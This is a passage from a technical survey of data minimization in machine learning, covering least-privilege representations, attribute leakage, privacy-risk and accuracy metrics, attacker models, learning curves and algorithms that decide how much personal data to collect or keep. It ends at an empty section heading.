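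More generally, if Z is only the predicted label, seeing Z instead of the true label can raise an attacker's success rate by no more percentage points than the classifier's error rate. An attacker who knows the true label could treat it as the prediction and make the same guesses, except about people the classifier got wrong. A phone that can compute the answer itself can therefore come close to least privilege in practice, even though it fails the formal condition. Under the theorem, more harm is possible when the phone has to send a richer representation.

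The same caution applies to a comparison with local differential privacy, in which a device randomizes its record so that the probability of any given Z differs by at most a factor of 2^ε between any two records. Stadler and colleagues prove that such a Z satisfies the least-privilege condition with γ = ε. They conclude that least-privilege learning cannot preserve more accuracy than differential privacy, but their proof does not establish the converse, that a Z satisfying the least-privilege condition also satisfies local differential privacy with ε = γ. A device that reports a yes-or-no fact truthfully 90% of the time satisfies the least-privilege condition with γ = 0.85, but local differential privacy with ε = 0.85 would allow it to report truthfully only 64% of the time. Least privilege allows more accurate reports here because it limits only an attacker's average success over the population,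 while local differential privacy limits what Z can reveal about each person.

### Which attributes leaked in experiments

Stadler and colleagues measured whether useful representations leak attributes that people care about. They used LFWA+, a set of 13,143 face photographs with yes-or-no labels, and chose 12 subjective attributes so that their assumption about noise was plausible. Each attribute in turn was the task, and the attacker tried to infer the others. The classifier was a small image network, and Z was its last-layer representation. The attacker had a fifth of the photographs with their labels and trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on Z and Y. The researchers compared this attacker with one who knew only Y, and averaged the results over five runs.

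For every task, the attacker's gain on at least one attribute exceeded the representation's utility. A network trained to detect smiles revealed whether a person was white, and one trained to detect oval faces revealed a lot about gender. These attributes can lead to discrimination, which is Stadler and colleagues' best answer to the objection that the leaked attribute might be meaningless.

They then retrained each network to hide the attribute that had leaked most. Leakage of that attribute fell, but in every case the gain on some other attribute exceeded the task's utility, an effect they compare to whack-a-mole. A different hiding method, tested on census records with income as the task, left the gain on two of four attributes (age, education, race and sex) above the task's utility. The pattern also held for a larger image network, for earlier layers, for the model updates that devices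 share in federated learning, and for 5.2 million Texas hospital records.

The threshold is crude because the possible gain depends on how common an attribute's most frequent value is. If 80% of people share a value, guessing that value is already right 80% of the time, so no attacker can improve on it by more than a factor of 1.25. When a task's label is this lopsided, even a perfect classifier has low utility on this scale, and an attacker's gain on a more evenly split attribute can easily exceed it.

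A designer who cannot list every attribute can limit the total information in Z instead. In *Variational Leakage*, Atashin, Gündüz and colleagues (2021) suggest training a network to maximize I(Y;Z) − β·I(X;Z), where a larger β makes it discard more of the record. This works against attackers with unknown aims because I(S;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Z), whatever S is. But I(X;Z) cannot fall below I(Y;Z), so the limit is never lower than the amount of information the task uses.

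### Hiding one attribute beyond the label

None of this rules out hiding one named attribute well enough that the data reveals no more about it than the task label does. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect smiles while hiding gender. It detected smiles with 86.2% accuracy, and an attacker with access to the representation inferred gender with 54.8% accuracy. Knowing only whether the person is smiling is enough to guess gender with 58.0% accuracy, so Eid and colleagues concluded that the representation reveals no more about gender than the predicted label does. However, an attacker against their unprotected network reached only 56.9%, which is also below 58.0%, so a network can pass this test without any protection.

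He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, showed how the test can miss a leak. They used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. An attacker's score was how often it ranked a random patient with a tube above a random patient without one, so guessing would score 0.5. An attacker who knew only the diagnosis scored 0.886. After a standard method removed the average difference between the representations of patients with and without tubes, an attacker with only the representation scored 0.804, which looks safe because it is below 0.886. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker still scored 0.771, compared with 0.870 before the removal.

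He and colleagues also proved that when the label and the attribute S are related, a Z that helps to predict the label cannot hide S both in the whole population and among people with the same label. If Z reveals nothing about tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, it still reveals what the diagnosis implies about tubes. Hiding that as well lowers accuracy and makes Z reveal something about tubes within the diagnosis groups.

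They therefore changed the method to remove the average difference separately within each diagnosis. A simple linear classifier for detecting collapsed lungs had scored 0.907 on the original data and 0.731 after the standard removal. With the changed method, it scored 0.865. The attacker's score within diagnosis groups barely moved, from 0.771 to 0.767, because equal averages do not stop an attacker who uses more complex patterns.

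## How are accuracy and privacy risk measured?

In the least-privilege experiments, utility and leakage were both measured as ratios of success rates. Researchers who build minimizers mostly use simpler measures, the share of wrong predictions for utility and the success of a particular attack for privacy risk. Two teams can still report very different figures for the same reduction if they test the model on different records or assume different attackers.

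### Accuracy on reduced records or on full ones

In their 2023 paper, Staab and colleagues measure what they call utility risk, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier that receives only the reduced record:

utility risk = min over f of Pr[ f(Z) ≠ Y ]

Researchers cannot be sure of finding the best classifier, so in practice they train a small neural network on reduced records and count its mistakes on the reduced records of people who were not in the training data.

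Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, start from a model trained on full records and set a limit on how much worse its replacement may be. Let f_X be the model trained on full records and f_Z the model trained on reduced ones. If we measure quality by the error rate, a reduction is acceptable when

Pr[ f_Z(X) ≠ Y ] − Pr[ f_X(X) ≠ Y ] ≤ α

Here α is the largest permitted drop in accuracy. If the full-data model is right 90% of the time and α is 0.02, the new model, f_Z, must be right at least 88% of the time. Both models make predictions from the full record X, although f_Z was trained on reduced records.

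The measured drop in accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of test records. Suppose that high blood pressure alone determines whether a patient has a disease, that half of the patients have the disease, and that the hospital deletes the blood pressure of a random half of its patients. A model can still learn the rule from the other half. When it is tested on full records, it is right almost every time, so the drop is close to zero. When it is tested on records with the same random gaps, it has to guess for half of the patients and is right 75% of the time. If the hospital deletes blood pressure for everyone, the model never learns to use it, and accuracy drops on both kinds of test records.

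Ganesh and colleagues' test therefore suits a hospital that wants to remove some of its training data but will still ask each new patient for all the information. It doesn't measure how well the hospital could serve new patients who provide less. Staab and colleagues' test does, because in their scheme new patients also fill in the reduced form.

The figure also depends on how blanks are filled and how large a drop in accuracy is permitted. Many models cannot handle blanks, so Ganesh and colleagues fill each one with the value they would expect from the person's other attributes. With a better method, the same reduction in data would lower measured accuracy less. The permitted drop is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate guessing would be. If 80% of patients are healthy, guessing "healthy" every time is 80% accurate, so a fall from 90% to 85% removes half of what the records contributed.

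### Why the amount of data removed is a poor measure of risk

The simplest measure of privacy risk is the number of attributes an attacker would obtain. Staab and colleagues call this measure naive in their 2025 survey because attributes are correlated. For example, if a hospital deletes the smoking column but keeps the lung measurements, the count falls by one, but an attacker may still be able to infer who smokes.

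Counting columns also ignores generalization. The normalized certainty penalty, a score from research on anonymizing data, takes it into account. An exact value scores 0, and a coarser one scores

(number of original values in the group) / (number of possible values)

If ages run from 0 to 99, the range 60–69 scores 0.1 and a blank scores 1. The score for a whole dataset is a weighted sum over the attributes, averaged over the people. A high score means the reduction removed a lot of detail.

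The penalty fails on the four-value example because it scores both merges 0.5, as every group holds two of the four values. Yet merging 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 reveals S, while merging 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 hides it. Staab and colleagues (2023) make this objection using an attribute that determines whether a patient needs medication. The mutual information I(X;Z) has the same defect because it is also equal for both merges. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026), which applies data minimization to surveillance-style video, also objects that information loss does not directly measure what leaks in practice.

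Staab and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure risk by running attacks. This solves the problem only if the attacker tries to infer the right fact. An attacker who tries to recover the exact value of X is right half the time under either merge, so that attack would not distinguish the two merges. The attacker has to try to infer S, so somebody must have thought of S beforehand.

Simple scores have some support from research on synthetic data, which are artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) compared the results of attacks with statistical scores, such as the distance from an artificial record to the nearest real one. The two correlated strongly, and the statistical scores were steadier and much faster to compute. Most measures rose in proportion to the amount of real data leaking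 into the artificial records. Such scores may therefore work as a quick check on how much leaks, although the objection from the four-value example still applies to them.

### Eight attackers

Staab and colleagues (2023) test a reduction against eight attackers. All eight know the rule g, because anyone who fills in the form can see its age ranges. They also have reduced records from a breach and a small set of full records, from which they can learn how attributes correlate. In the experiments, these full records were the same ones the minimizer was trained on, which favors the attackers. The designer marks some attributes as personal. The attackers differ in what else they know and what they want.

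| Attacker | Extra knowledge | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | None | Recover all personal attributes |
| High-certainty reconstruction | None | Recover personal attributes, answering only in the cases it is surest of |
| Non-personal knowledge | The person's exact non-personal attributes | Recover all personal attributes |
| Partial personal knowledge | The exact non-personal attributes and some personal ones | Recover one more personal attribute |
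| Leave-one-out | Every exact attribute but one | Recover the missing one |
| Multi-breach | The same people's records, reduced by a different rule | Recover all personal attributes |
| Linkability | Two lists with different exact attributes of the same people | Match the entries that belong to one person |
| Singling out | None | Find a description that fits exactly one person |

The multi-breach attacker can learn more when an organization changes the ranges on its form between breaches. If one breach gives Clara's age as 60–69 and another gives it as 55–64, she must be between 60 and 64, so a random guess at her exact age has a one in five chance of being right instead of one in ten.

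The linkability attacker might hold a list of occupations and a list of birthplaces. The attacker learns from the breached records which occupations are common among people from each place, and uses these frequencies to pair entries from the two lists.

The singling-out attacker looks for a description that matches only one person, like the one that let Clara's neighbour identify her. Staab and colleagues measure this risk by counting how many people share the rarest reduced record. The attacker has succeeded if that count is one.

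The selection follows a 2014 opinion on anonymization by an advisory body of EU data protection authorities, which named inference, linkability and singling out as the threats to consider. This link to policy helps organizations that must justify their choices to a regulator. None of the eight involves attacking the trained model to find out whose records it learned from.

### How an attack becomes a number

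For the reconstruction attacker, Staab and colleagues report the average share of personal attributes it gets wrong. If P is the set of personal attributes and h_p(Z) is the attacker's guess at attribute p, the score is

reconstruction error = (1/|P|) Σ Pr[ h_p(Z) ≠ X_p ], summed over p in P

Only an exact match counts as a success. If Clara is 61, a guess of 62 is as wrong as a guess of 20.

Ganesh and colleagues give credit for coming close. They scale every attribute to run from 0 to 1 and measure the straight-line distance between each person's full record x and the attacker's reconstruction x̂:

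reconstruction risk = (1/n) Σ exp( −‖x − x̂‖ ), summed over n people

The attacker reconstructs a reduced record by copying the values that remain and filling the blanks with the same method that prepares the data for training. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the reconstruction's distance from the original record grows. The paper calls this a Gaussian kernel, but a Gaussian would square the distance.

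This score is hard to interpret alone, because an attacker who has no data about a person can still score well. For example, if a record has a single attribute whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, someone who always guesses 0.5 gets an average score of 0.79. A risk score of 0.79 after heavy minimization could therefore mean that the reduced data reveal nothing.

The score also depends on how many attributes a record has. If every value in a reconstruction is off by 0.1, the score is 0.67 for a record with 16 attributes and 0.45 for one with 64, although the attacker knows each attribute equally well in both cases. A lower score on one dataset than on another therefore does not show that the people in the lower-scoring dataset are better protected.

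To measure re-identification, Ganesh and colleagues give the attacker a list of known people. For each one, the attacker ranks the reduced records from the most to the least likely match. The score is the mean reciprocal rank:

re-identification risk = (1/n) Σ 1/(rank of the true match), summed over n people

Suppose an attacker looks for three people and ranks their true records first, second and fourth. The score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 0.58, although only one of the three top choices was correct. How much privacy risk this score indicates depends on the number of candidate records. Random ranking scores 0.52 on average with four candidates, so the attacker has learned little in that case, but it scores less than 0.01 with a thousand.

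In the experiments, the attacker's list contained the complete original records, so the attacker only had to work out which row belonged to which person. This is close to a worst case, since a real attacker would rarely know that much.

In membership inference, the attacker scores how likely each person's record is to have been in the training data and counts anyone above a chosen threshold as a member. Lowering the threshold catches more true members but also mislabels more outsiders, so the risk measure should not depend on one threshold. Ganesh and colleagues plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for all thresholds and report the area under the curve, the same kind of score as in the chest X-ray study. This area equals the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random outsider.

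### A better attacker moves the curve

The measured success of an attack is only a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. The attacker in an experiment is usually a neural network, and a different network, better training or a larger set of full records might recover more. A failed attack therefore does not prove that the data are safe. The measured accuracy of a trained classifier is also a lower bound, but underestimating accuracy is safe, whereas a hospital that underestimates its attackers exposes its patients' private information.

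Staab and colleagues (2023) tested how much measured risk depends on the attacker by repeating the reconstruction attack with larger networks. For one reduction designed by a neural network, a slightly larger attack network cut the reconstruction error from 0.39 to 0.30. For a reduction designed by a decision tree, the error stayed at 0.36, so the stronger attacker reversed which of the two reductions looked safer. A curve of accuracy against risk therefore applies only to the attacker used to measure it, and a different attacker can shift the whole curve or change which minimizer appears best.

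Running several attacks and reporting the strongest gives a tighter lower bound on privacy risk than running only one. *Nonlinear Data Integration via Kernel Methods for Data Collaboration Analysis* (2026) does this with three reconstruction attacks on images.

Privacy tests should also use attacks that are adapted to the defence. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) lists common faults in tests of membership inference, including attacks that are weak or not adapted, averages over a whole dataset, and comparisons with weak versions of differential privacy. Ganesh and colleagues used a strong recent attack in their membership test but did not adapt it to the defence, because they assumed the attacker did not know that the training data had been reduced. An attacker who knew the rule used to reduce the data could imitate it and might do better.

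An attacker's prior knowledge matters as much as the quality of the attack. According to the 2025 survey, this side information does the most damage when it is closely correlated with the sensitive attributes or overlaps with the reduced data. A linkability test can use only the outside lists that the researchers have, so it will understate the risk if real attackers have better ones.

### Averages and axes that mislead

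Averaging an attacker's success rate over several attributes can hide which ones leaked. Suppose an attacker tries to infer whether patients smoke, which they could guess correctly 50% of the time without any data, and their exact age, which is almost impossible to guess. An average success rate of 50% could mean 50% on each, in which case only age has leaked, or 80% on smoking and 20% on age, in which case both have leaked.

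Attributes with many possible values can also dominate the average. In one of Staab and colleagues' census datasets, occupation has 477 categories, and a few attributes of this kind account for most of the average error once the data are coarse. Their survey recommends reporting the attacker's success on every attribute as well as the average. (Averages over people raise a separate problem, because they can hide the individuals at greatest risk.)

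Each figure should also be compared with the result of guessing, because an attacker's error alone can make protection look weaker than it is. In another census example from the 2023 paper, the attacker's average error after minimization was 0.23, meaning the attacker was right 77% of the time. Always guessing the most common value of each attribute would have given an error of 0.275, so minimization achieved about 84% of the protection that deleting everything could offer.

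Papers also differ in whether a high value means high or low privacy risk. Ganesh and colleagues plot the attacker's success, so a high value means high risk. Staab and colleagues plot the attacker's error, which is high when risk is low, even though they call it "empirical privacy risk".

| Measure | Value when the attacker can only guess | Value when the attack is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (Staab and colleagues) | Error of guessing the most common values | 0 |
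| Reconstruction risk (Ganesh and colleagues) | Above 0, depending on the data | 1 |
| Mean reciprocal rank (Ganesh and colleagues) | Near 0 for a long list of candidates | 1 |
| Area under the curve for membership | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mutual information I(S;Z) | 0 | H(S) |

### No agreed standard

The 2025 survey found no standard dataset and no consensus on how to measure utility or privacy, or how to compare tradeoffs between them. Studies that aim to minimize data have worked almost entirely with tables and recommender system ratings, so their methods are largely untested on images and free text.

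Researchers have not settled on a standard since then either, and those entering a new field still tend to build their own test. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) deletes personal details from chatbot messages or makes them vaguer, then measures how often two other language models can guess the original words. Those success rates cannot be compared with a mean reciprocal rank on bank records.

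*Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (August 2026), a survey of systems that identify what people are doing on camera, found that video datasets also rarely specify which attacks to run. It proposes a benchmark with fixed training and test sets, several labelled private attributes, and a shared set of attackers, including some that retrain against the defence. It also recommends testing across datasets and publishing attack code so that other teams can reproduce the results.

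In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) studied recommender systems and found that the amount of data a designer could remove depended on the performance target, the model, the length of a user's history and the complexity of their tastes. They concluded that these differences make a single standard for how much data is "necessary" difficult to implement. Researchers could still use shared test data and attacks, and report the guessing baseline alongside every result.

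## How much data can go before accuracy falls?

Accuracy rarely falls in proportion to the amount of data removed. The first cuts often have little effect because many records are similar and many attributes overlap. Later cuts of the same proportion lower accuracy much more.

### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's error on new records depends on n, the number of records in its training data. A common formula for it is

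error = c + a · n^(−b)

Here c is the error that remains however many records the model learns from, a sets how much error a small training set adds, and b sets how fast that added error shrinks as n grows. Suppose a hospital's classifier has c = 0.10, a = 0.5 and b = 0.5.

| Records | Error |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10.05% |
| 10,000 | 10.50% |
| 100 | 15.00% |

Cutting a dataset from a million records to 10,000 lowers accuracy by 0.45 percentage points, while cutting it from 10,000 to 100 lowers accuracy by 4.5 points. Both cuts remove 99% of the records, but the first excludes the data of 990,000 people and the second of only 9,900.

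*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) explains the shape of the learning curve by how often each kind of situation appears in the data. If there are K equally common situations, the share of new cases that are unfamiliar, meaning their situation has not appeared in the first n records, is about e^(−n/K), which soon becomes negligible. If some situations are common and a long tail of others is rare, the share falls as a power of n. For example, when the k-th most common situation has a frequency proportional to 1/k², about 7% of new cases are unfamiliar after 100 records and 0.7% after 10,000. Later records mostly add information about rare cases.

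Real learning curves vary more than this. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021), a review, found evidence for both power laws and exponentials, as well as models that got worse with more training data. It concluded that no single formula fits every case. A hospital therefore has to measure its own curve.

Horizontal minimization reduces n, the number of patients, which moves the hospital along its curve. Vertical minimization changes the curve. If the hospital deletes an attribute that helps to predict the disease, c rises, and recruiting more patients cannot lower it.

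### Attributes that repeat each other

How much c rises depends on what the remaining attributes already reveal. Ganesh and colleagues derived a formula for the case in which the label is a number and all the data follow Gaussian distributions. If the attributes are independent of each other, dropping attribute i raises the lowest achievable mean squared error by

Cov(X_i, Y)² / Var(X_i)

This is zero for an attribute that is uncorrelated with the label, and it is never negative.

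The loss can be far smaller when attributes overlap. Suppose the hospital predicts blood pressure from weight and waist size, with all three scaled to a variance of 1. Weight and waist size each have a correlation of 0.6 with blood pressure. If they were independent of each other, dropping waist size would raise the error by 0.36. If their correlation were 0.9, the error would rise by only 0.02, because weight already supplies most of that information. The overlap would also help an attacker infer the deleted waist sizes, since weight would account for 81% of their variation.

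Testing attributes one at a time can also make a necessary one look useless. Suppose the label is whether two yes-or-no attributes match, and each is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the other. Neither attribute predicts the label alone, but together they determine it.

### When fewer attributes give a better model

Dropping an attribute can raise the accuracy of a model trained on limited data, even though it cannot raise the best achievable accuracy. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, half of them ill, and 1,000 yes-or-no columns that have nothing to do with the illness. By chance, the best-matching column will typically agree with the diagnosis for about 66 of the 100 patients. A classifier that relies on it will be right only half the time on new patients. With 10,000 patients, the best-matching column agrees only about 52% of the time, so a classifier is less likely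 to rely on it.

Dropping weak attributes can slightly raise c in the learning curve and lower a. If c rises from 0.10 to 0.11 and a falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the smaller record gives a more accurate classifier if the hospital has fewer than 900 patients. Programmers were removing unhelpful attributes for this reason long before anyone did it to comply with privacy law, as Finck and Biega (2021) point out in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*.

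The Norwegian Tax Administration's error-detection system, which uses 30 of 500 candidate variables, is a well-known example of a model that needs few attributes. According to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority's report *Artificial intelligence and privacy* (2018), the candidates covered taxpayers' demography, life history and tax returns, and the final 30 include age, income, assets, and deductions in the current and previous year. The report concludes that 30 were enough for the administration's goal, but it gives no accuracy figures for either set, and the Authority doesn't know how the administration chose the 30. The report also doesn't mention the administration collecting less data from taxpayers because the model uses less.

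### A rule for when to stop collecting

The same report advises organizations to start with a small amount of training data and watch for when the learning curve flattens. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into an algorithm called FIDO, which requires some initial data and a validation set (data held back to measure error).

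1. Collect a batch of new data.
2. Train the model on samples of increasing size from everything collected so far, measure the error of each version on the validation set, and fit a curve to the results.
3. Calculate the slope of the curve at the current amount of data. If one more item would reduce the error by less than a preset threshold, stop. Otherwise return to step 1.

On the hospital's curve, one more record reduces the error by about 0.25 · n^(−1.5). If the hospital stops adding records when another thousand would improve accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points, it stops at about 18,400 patients. If it sets the threshold ten times lower, it stops at about 85,500 patients and gains only another 0.2 percentage points.

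Shanmugam and colleagues tested FIDO on film ratings from MovieLens and business ratings from Google, using samples of 500 to 5,000 users. The model had to predict ratings it had not seen. FIDO started with 10% of the ratings and could request up to 70% more, while the rest were used for validation and testing. The table shows how much of the available data FIDO collected from 1,500 Google users when it used different curves at one threshold.

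| Curve | Share collected |
|---|---|
| Reference stopping point, calculated from all the data | 42% |
| FIDO's curve, in three pieces | 41% |
| c + a · n^(−b) | 53% |
| a · n^(−b), with no floor | 62% |
| Power law with an exponential cutoff | 25% |

FIDO's curve joins three power laws. The first covers an early phase in which the model has too little data to learn much, the second covers steady improvement, and the third covers a final phase in which the error barely falls. With a single power law, the system stops collecting data too late because the curve extends the steady improvement into the flat phase. Even with the formula that includes a floor, c, the system collected about a quarter more data than the reference.

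The reference point moved from 35% to 47% when the researchers increased the batch size from 0.5% to 7% of the available ratings. Stopping points also varied more on the smaller datasets, where the validation sets were smaller. FIDO assumes that more data never makes predictions worse. This was false for about 20% of individual users, so FIDO worked less well when it fitted a separate curve to each person.

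The researchers also tried requesting the ratings the model was least sure about, which usually requires less data than choosing at random. This worked poorly when the initial data covered only some of the users or items. They recommend random collection, partly because it produces a smoother curve that is easier to fit.

### How much of a user's history a recommender needs

FIDO limits the data a service collects for training. An earlier paper, *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020), examined how much data a recommender system needs about each person it serves. The researchers gave the system all the ratings from 70% of about 2,500 MovieLens users. For each remaining user, they gave it only a few ratings and used it to predict other ratings by that user. The table shows the typical size of the errors (root mean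 squared error), in stars on a 0.5-to-5 scale, when the researchers chose those few ratings at random.

| Ratings visible per person | Share withheld | Nearest neighbours | Matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available | 0% | 0.915 | 0.818 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |

The nearest-neighbour method predicts a rating from the 30 most similar users, who are hard to identify when there are only a few films to compare. Matrix factorization, which summarizes each user and film as a short list of numbers, lost only 0.025 stars of accuracy when 90% of a person's ratings were withheld.

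These losses are small partly because a full history contributed little. Ratings of 3, 3.5 and 4 made up 61% of the total, so a guess near the middle is seldom far wrong. On a separate measure of how well it ranked films, matrix factorization scored 0.793 both with one rating per person and with all of them. This suggests that almost none of the history was necessary for good rankings, or that the system was barely personalizing them.

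Accuracy sometimes depended more on which ratings the system received than on how many. Matrix factorization had an error of 0.886 when given the rating for a person's favourite film. The error rose to 0.999 when it was given the ratings for their 15 favourites, probably because favourites show only one side of a person's taste.

Biega and colleagues gave every user the same quota. Leysen and colleagues instead fixed the quality of the recommendations and looked for the smallest history that would achieve it for each user. If X is a user's full history, Z the part that remains and Q the quality of the resulting ranking, the problem is

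minimize |Z| subject to Q(Z) / Q(X) ≥ η

where η is the share of the original quality to preserve. Their own algorithm starts with the full history and repeatedly deletes the item whose loss does the least harm, until any further deletion would break the limit. They compared it with several others on film histories from Netflix and MovieLens and listening histories from the Million Song Dataset. The table shows the smallest share of the data that any of the greedy algorithms kept, as a range over the three datasets.

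| Recommender | Kept at η = 98% | Kept at η = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| EASE | 49.3–67.3% | 97.8–98.7% |
| ItemKNN | 15.5–49.1% | 88.2–99.9% |

Giving up 2% of quality made half or more of the data in some datasets unnecessary. The result for η = 100% partly reflects the scoring method. Leysen and colleagues could not observe what each user would have chosen next, so during the search they scored each reduced history by how closely its recommendations matched those from the full history. A perfect score therefore required the same top recommendations in the same order. When they checked against real choices they had held back, one way of shortening Netflix histories improved ItemKNN's rankings by about 1%.

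ItemKNN needs less data than EASE, but its recommendations are less accurate. On Netflix, EASE with half the data ranked films better than ItemKNN with all of it, scoring 0.375 against 0.324. How much data a model can do without is therefore a poor guide to which model an organization should use.

Choosing carefully what to delete made it possible to delete much more data. For Netflix users with 352 to 440 films in their histories, random selection had to keep 95% of the data for the recommender EASE to reach 99% of its original quality. The deletion algorithm kept 46%, but it ran EASE about 61,000 times per user, compared with 373 times for random selection.

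### Sensors and network traffic

A much shorter history can still identify its owner, so Shaowang, Liu and colleagues (2025) accounted for privacy risk when choosing which data to keep in *Algorithmic Data Minimization for Machine Learning over Internet-of-Things Data Streams*. They looked for the set of columns that made it hardest for a second model to infer the user's identity, or a stand-in such as a group of network addresses, while keeping accuracy on the main task above a set minimum.

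Testing every subset of columns is feasible only up to about 15 columns, which already gives 32,768 subsets. For larger datasets, the researchers first ranked the columns by usefulness, or by usefulness relative to how much they reveal about identity, and kept the best 10 to 15. They then tested every subset of those and accepted a 1% relative loss of accuracy.

| Task | Columns at the start | Accuracy, before and after | Users identified, before and after |
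|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting attacks (IoT-23) | 9 | 99.9%, 99.1% | 78.0%, 69.8% |
| Detecting attacks (CIC-IDS) | 74 | 98.0%, 97.0% | 57.7%, 45.9% |
| Recognizing device types | 22 | 70.6%, 70.0% | 62.0%, 50.9% |
| Identifying devices from traffic statistics | 36 | 95.6%, 94.8% | 69.5%, 52.8% |
| Identifying devices from raw packet bits | 2,667 | 98.1%, 92.5% | 86.4%, 57.0% |
| Recognizing body movements | 135 | 87.8%, 81.7% | 99.9%, 66.5% |
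| Recognizing online services from raw packet bits | 3,285 | 95.5%, 85.0% | 91.6%, 77.8% |

Four of the seven tasks lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, and in one of them identification fell by 16.7 points. The other three lost between 5.6 and 10.6 points despite the 1% limit, because the limit applied only to the second stage. In the service-recognition task, the ranking had discarded thousands of weakly useful columns before that stage, and no combination of the remaining ten was more than 85.7% accurate.

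The two device-identification rows use the same traffic in different forms. A traffic statistic summarizes many packets in one number, so a few columns can hold most of the information needed to identify a device. Ten packet bits can't replace the rest because each bit holds very little and the useful information is spread over too many of them.

### What the results take for granted

For each of these methods, someone has to decide beforehand how much accuracy is worth keeping, and the answer is sensitive to that decision. In one of Shanmugam and colleagues' tests, lowering the threshold to a fifth moved the reference stopping point from 21% of the data to 96%. Leysen and colleagues call such technical choices "arguably arbitrary", although these choices determine which data count as necessary. Shanmugam and colleagues also warn that an organization acting in bad faith could choose a model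 that requires a lot of data and then cite its learning curve as a justification.

The results also hold only for one purpose. A hospital that drops lung measurements because they don't help predict heart disease will have to ask its patients for them again if it later wants to predict lung cancer. Even if the purpose stays the same, the patients may change, and the hospital needs new validation data to tell whether its reduced records are still enough.

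The hardest problem is that someone usually has to see the full data to find out which parts were unnecessary. The Norwegian Tax Administration tested all its candidate variables before choosing among them, and Leysen and colleagues' algorithm starts with each user's complete history. Biega and colleagues acknowledge that a working system could not directly measure the loss of quality without the data it is meant to avoid collecting. FIDO avoids part of the problem by predicting the value of data it has not yet collected, but it needs some initial data to start.

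Staab and colleagues limit the exposure by asking a small group of people for full records, using these to design the reduction, and collecting only reduced records from everyone else. A larger group makes it easier to identify useful columns, but more people have to provide their full records. For example, with 100 full records, a hospital testing 1,000 columns cannot distinguish a useless column from one that predicts the diagnosis with 66% accuracy, but with 10,000 it can.

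## Does removing data protect the people in it?

Organizations can often delete most of their training data without losing much accuracy, but an attacker may still learn almost as much from what remains. Ganesh and colleagues (2024) tested this by deleting as much data as they could while keeping a model accurate, and then attacking the rest.

### Deleting data entry by entry

Most minimizers drop whole columns or whole records. Ganesh and colleagues wanted a minimizer to decide separately about each entry, meaning one attribute of one person, because the facts that matter can differ between people. A lender may need one applicant's medical history and have no use for another's, for example. Their problem has two levels:

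minimize the number of entries kept in Z, subject to L(f_Z) − L(f_X) ≤ α, where f_Z is the model that fits Z best

L is a model's average loss (its penalty for wrong answers) on the full records, and α is the largest increase in L that the designer permits. The outer level chooses which entries to keep, and the inner level trains f_Z on them. Testing one choice therefore takes a full training run, and even a table of 100 patients and ten attributes allows 2^1000 choices.

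The researchers reversed the search to make it manageable. They fixed the number of entries to keep and looked for the choice of entries that gave the best model. This let them find the smallest number that met the limit. They compared three simple baselines with three optimization algorithms.

| Method | Type | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature selection | Baseline | The columns least correlated with the label |
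| Random subsampling | Baseline | Whole records, at random |
| Individualized random subsampling | Baseline | Single entries, at random |
| Approximating the utility | Algorithm | The entries that would raise the loss least, estimated from the slopes of one trained model's loss |
| Modelling the utility | Algorithm | The entries whose absence mattered least, on average, across many models trained on randomly thinned data |
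| Evolutionary search | Algorithm | Whatever the best survivor of many rounds of trial and error leaves out |

The approximation is fast for simple models, but it captures only the first-order effect of a deletion, so it becomes unreliable when many entries are deleted. Modelling the utility treats each entry's effect as independent of the others, which is wrong for correlated columns. The evolutionary search makes neither assumption. It starts with random reductions, alters some by swapping ten kept entries for ten deleted ones, and combines others in pairs, preserving the keep-or-delete choices each pair shares and making the rest at random. Because it trains a model on every result before carrying the best into the next round, it takes far more computing than the other two methods.

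The main tests used records of 11,162 customers from a bank's telemarketing campaign and 1,797 small images of handwritten digits. Half of each dataset served as public data, used to test the models and to calculate the statistics for filling in missing values. A quarter, about 2,790 customers or 450 images, was the training data. The last quarter provided examples the models had not been trained on, for use in membership inference.

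The evolutionary search did best on the bank data. It kept 18.75% of the entries with a 2% drop in accuracy, and 6.25% with a 5% drop. The test customers' records were complete, so these figures don't show that the bank could ask new customers for less data. The approximation did best on the digits, where feature selection also worked well because no digit touches the outermost pixels. The researchers found similar redundancy in data on wines, in census records and in text.

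They then ran the evolutionary search five times on the bank data with different random numbers, keeping a quarter of the entries each time. No two of the datasets overlapped by more than 25.51%. If overlap means the share of one run's entries that another run also kept, two random selections would overlap by 25%. The runs therefore agreed barely more than random selections would, perhaps partly because each began with random reductions. A bank has a weak argument if it calls its data "necessary" because an algorithm kept them, since another run would have kept mostly different entries and the model would have performed as well. Some of these equally useful datasets may also expose people less than others, so there may be room to improve privacy.

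### What the attackers could still do

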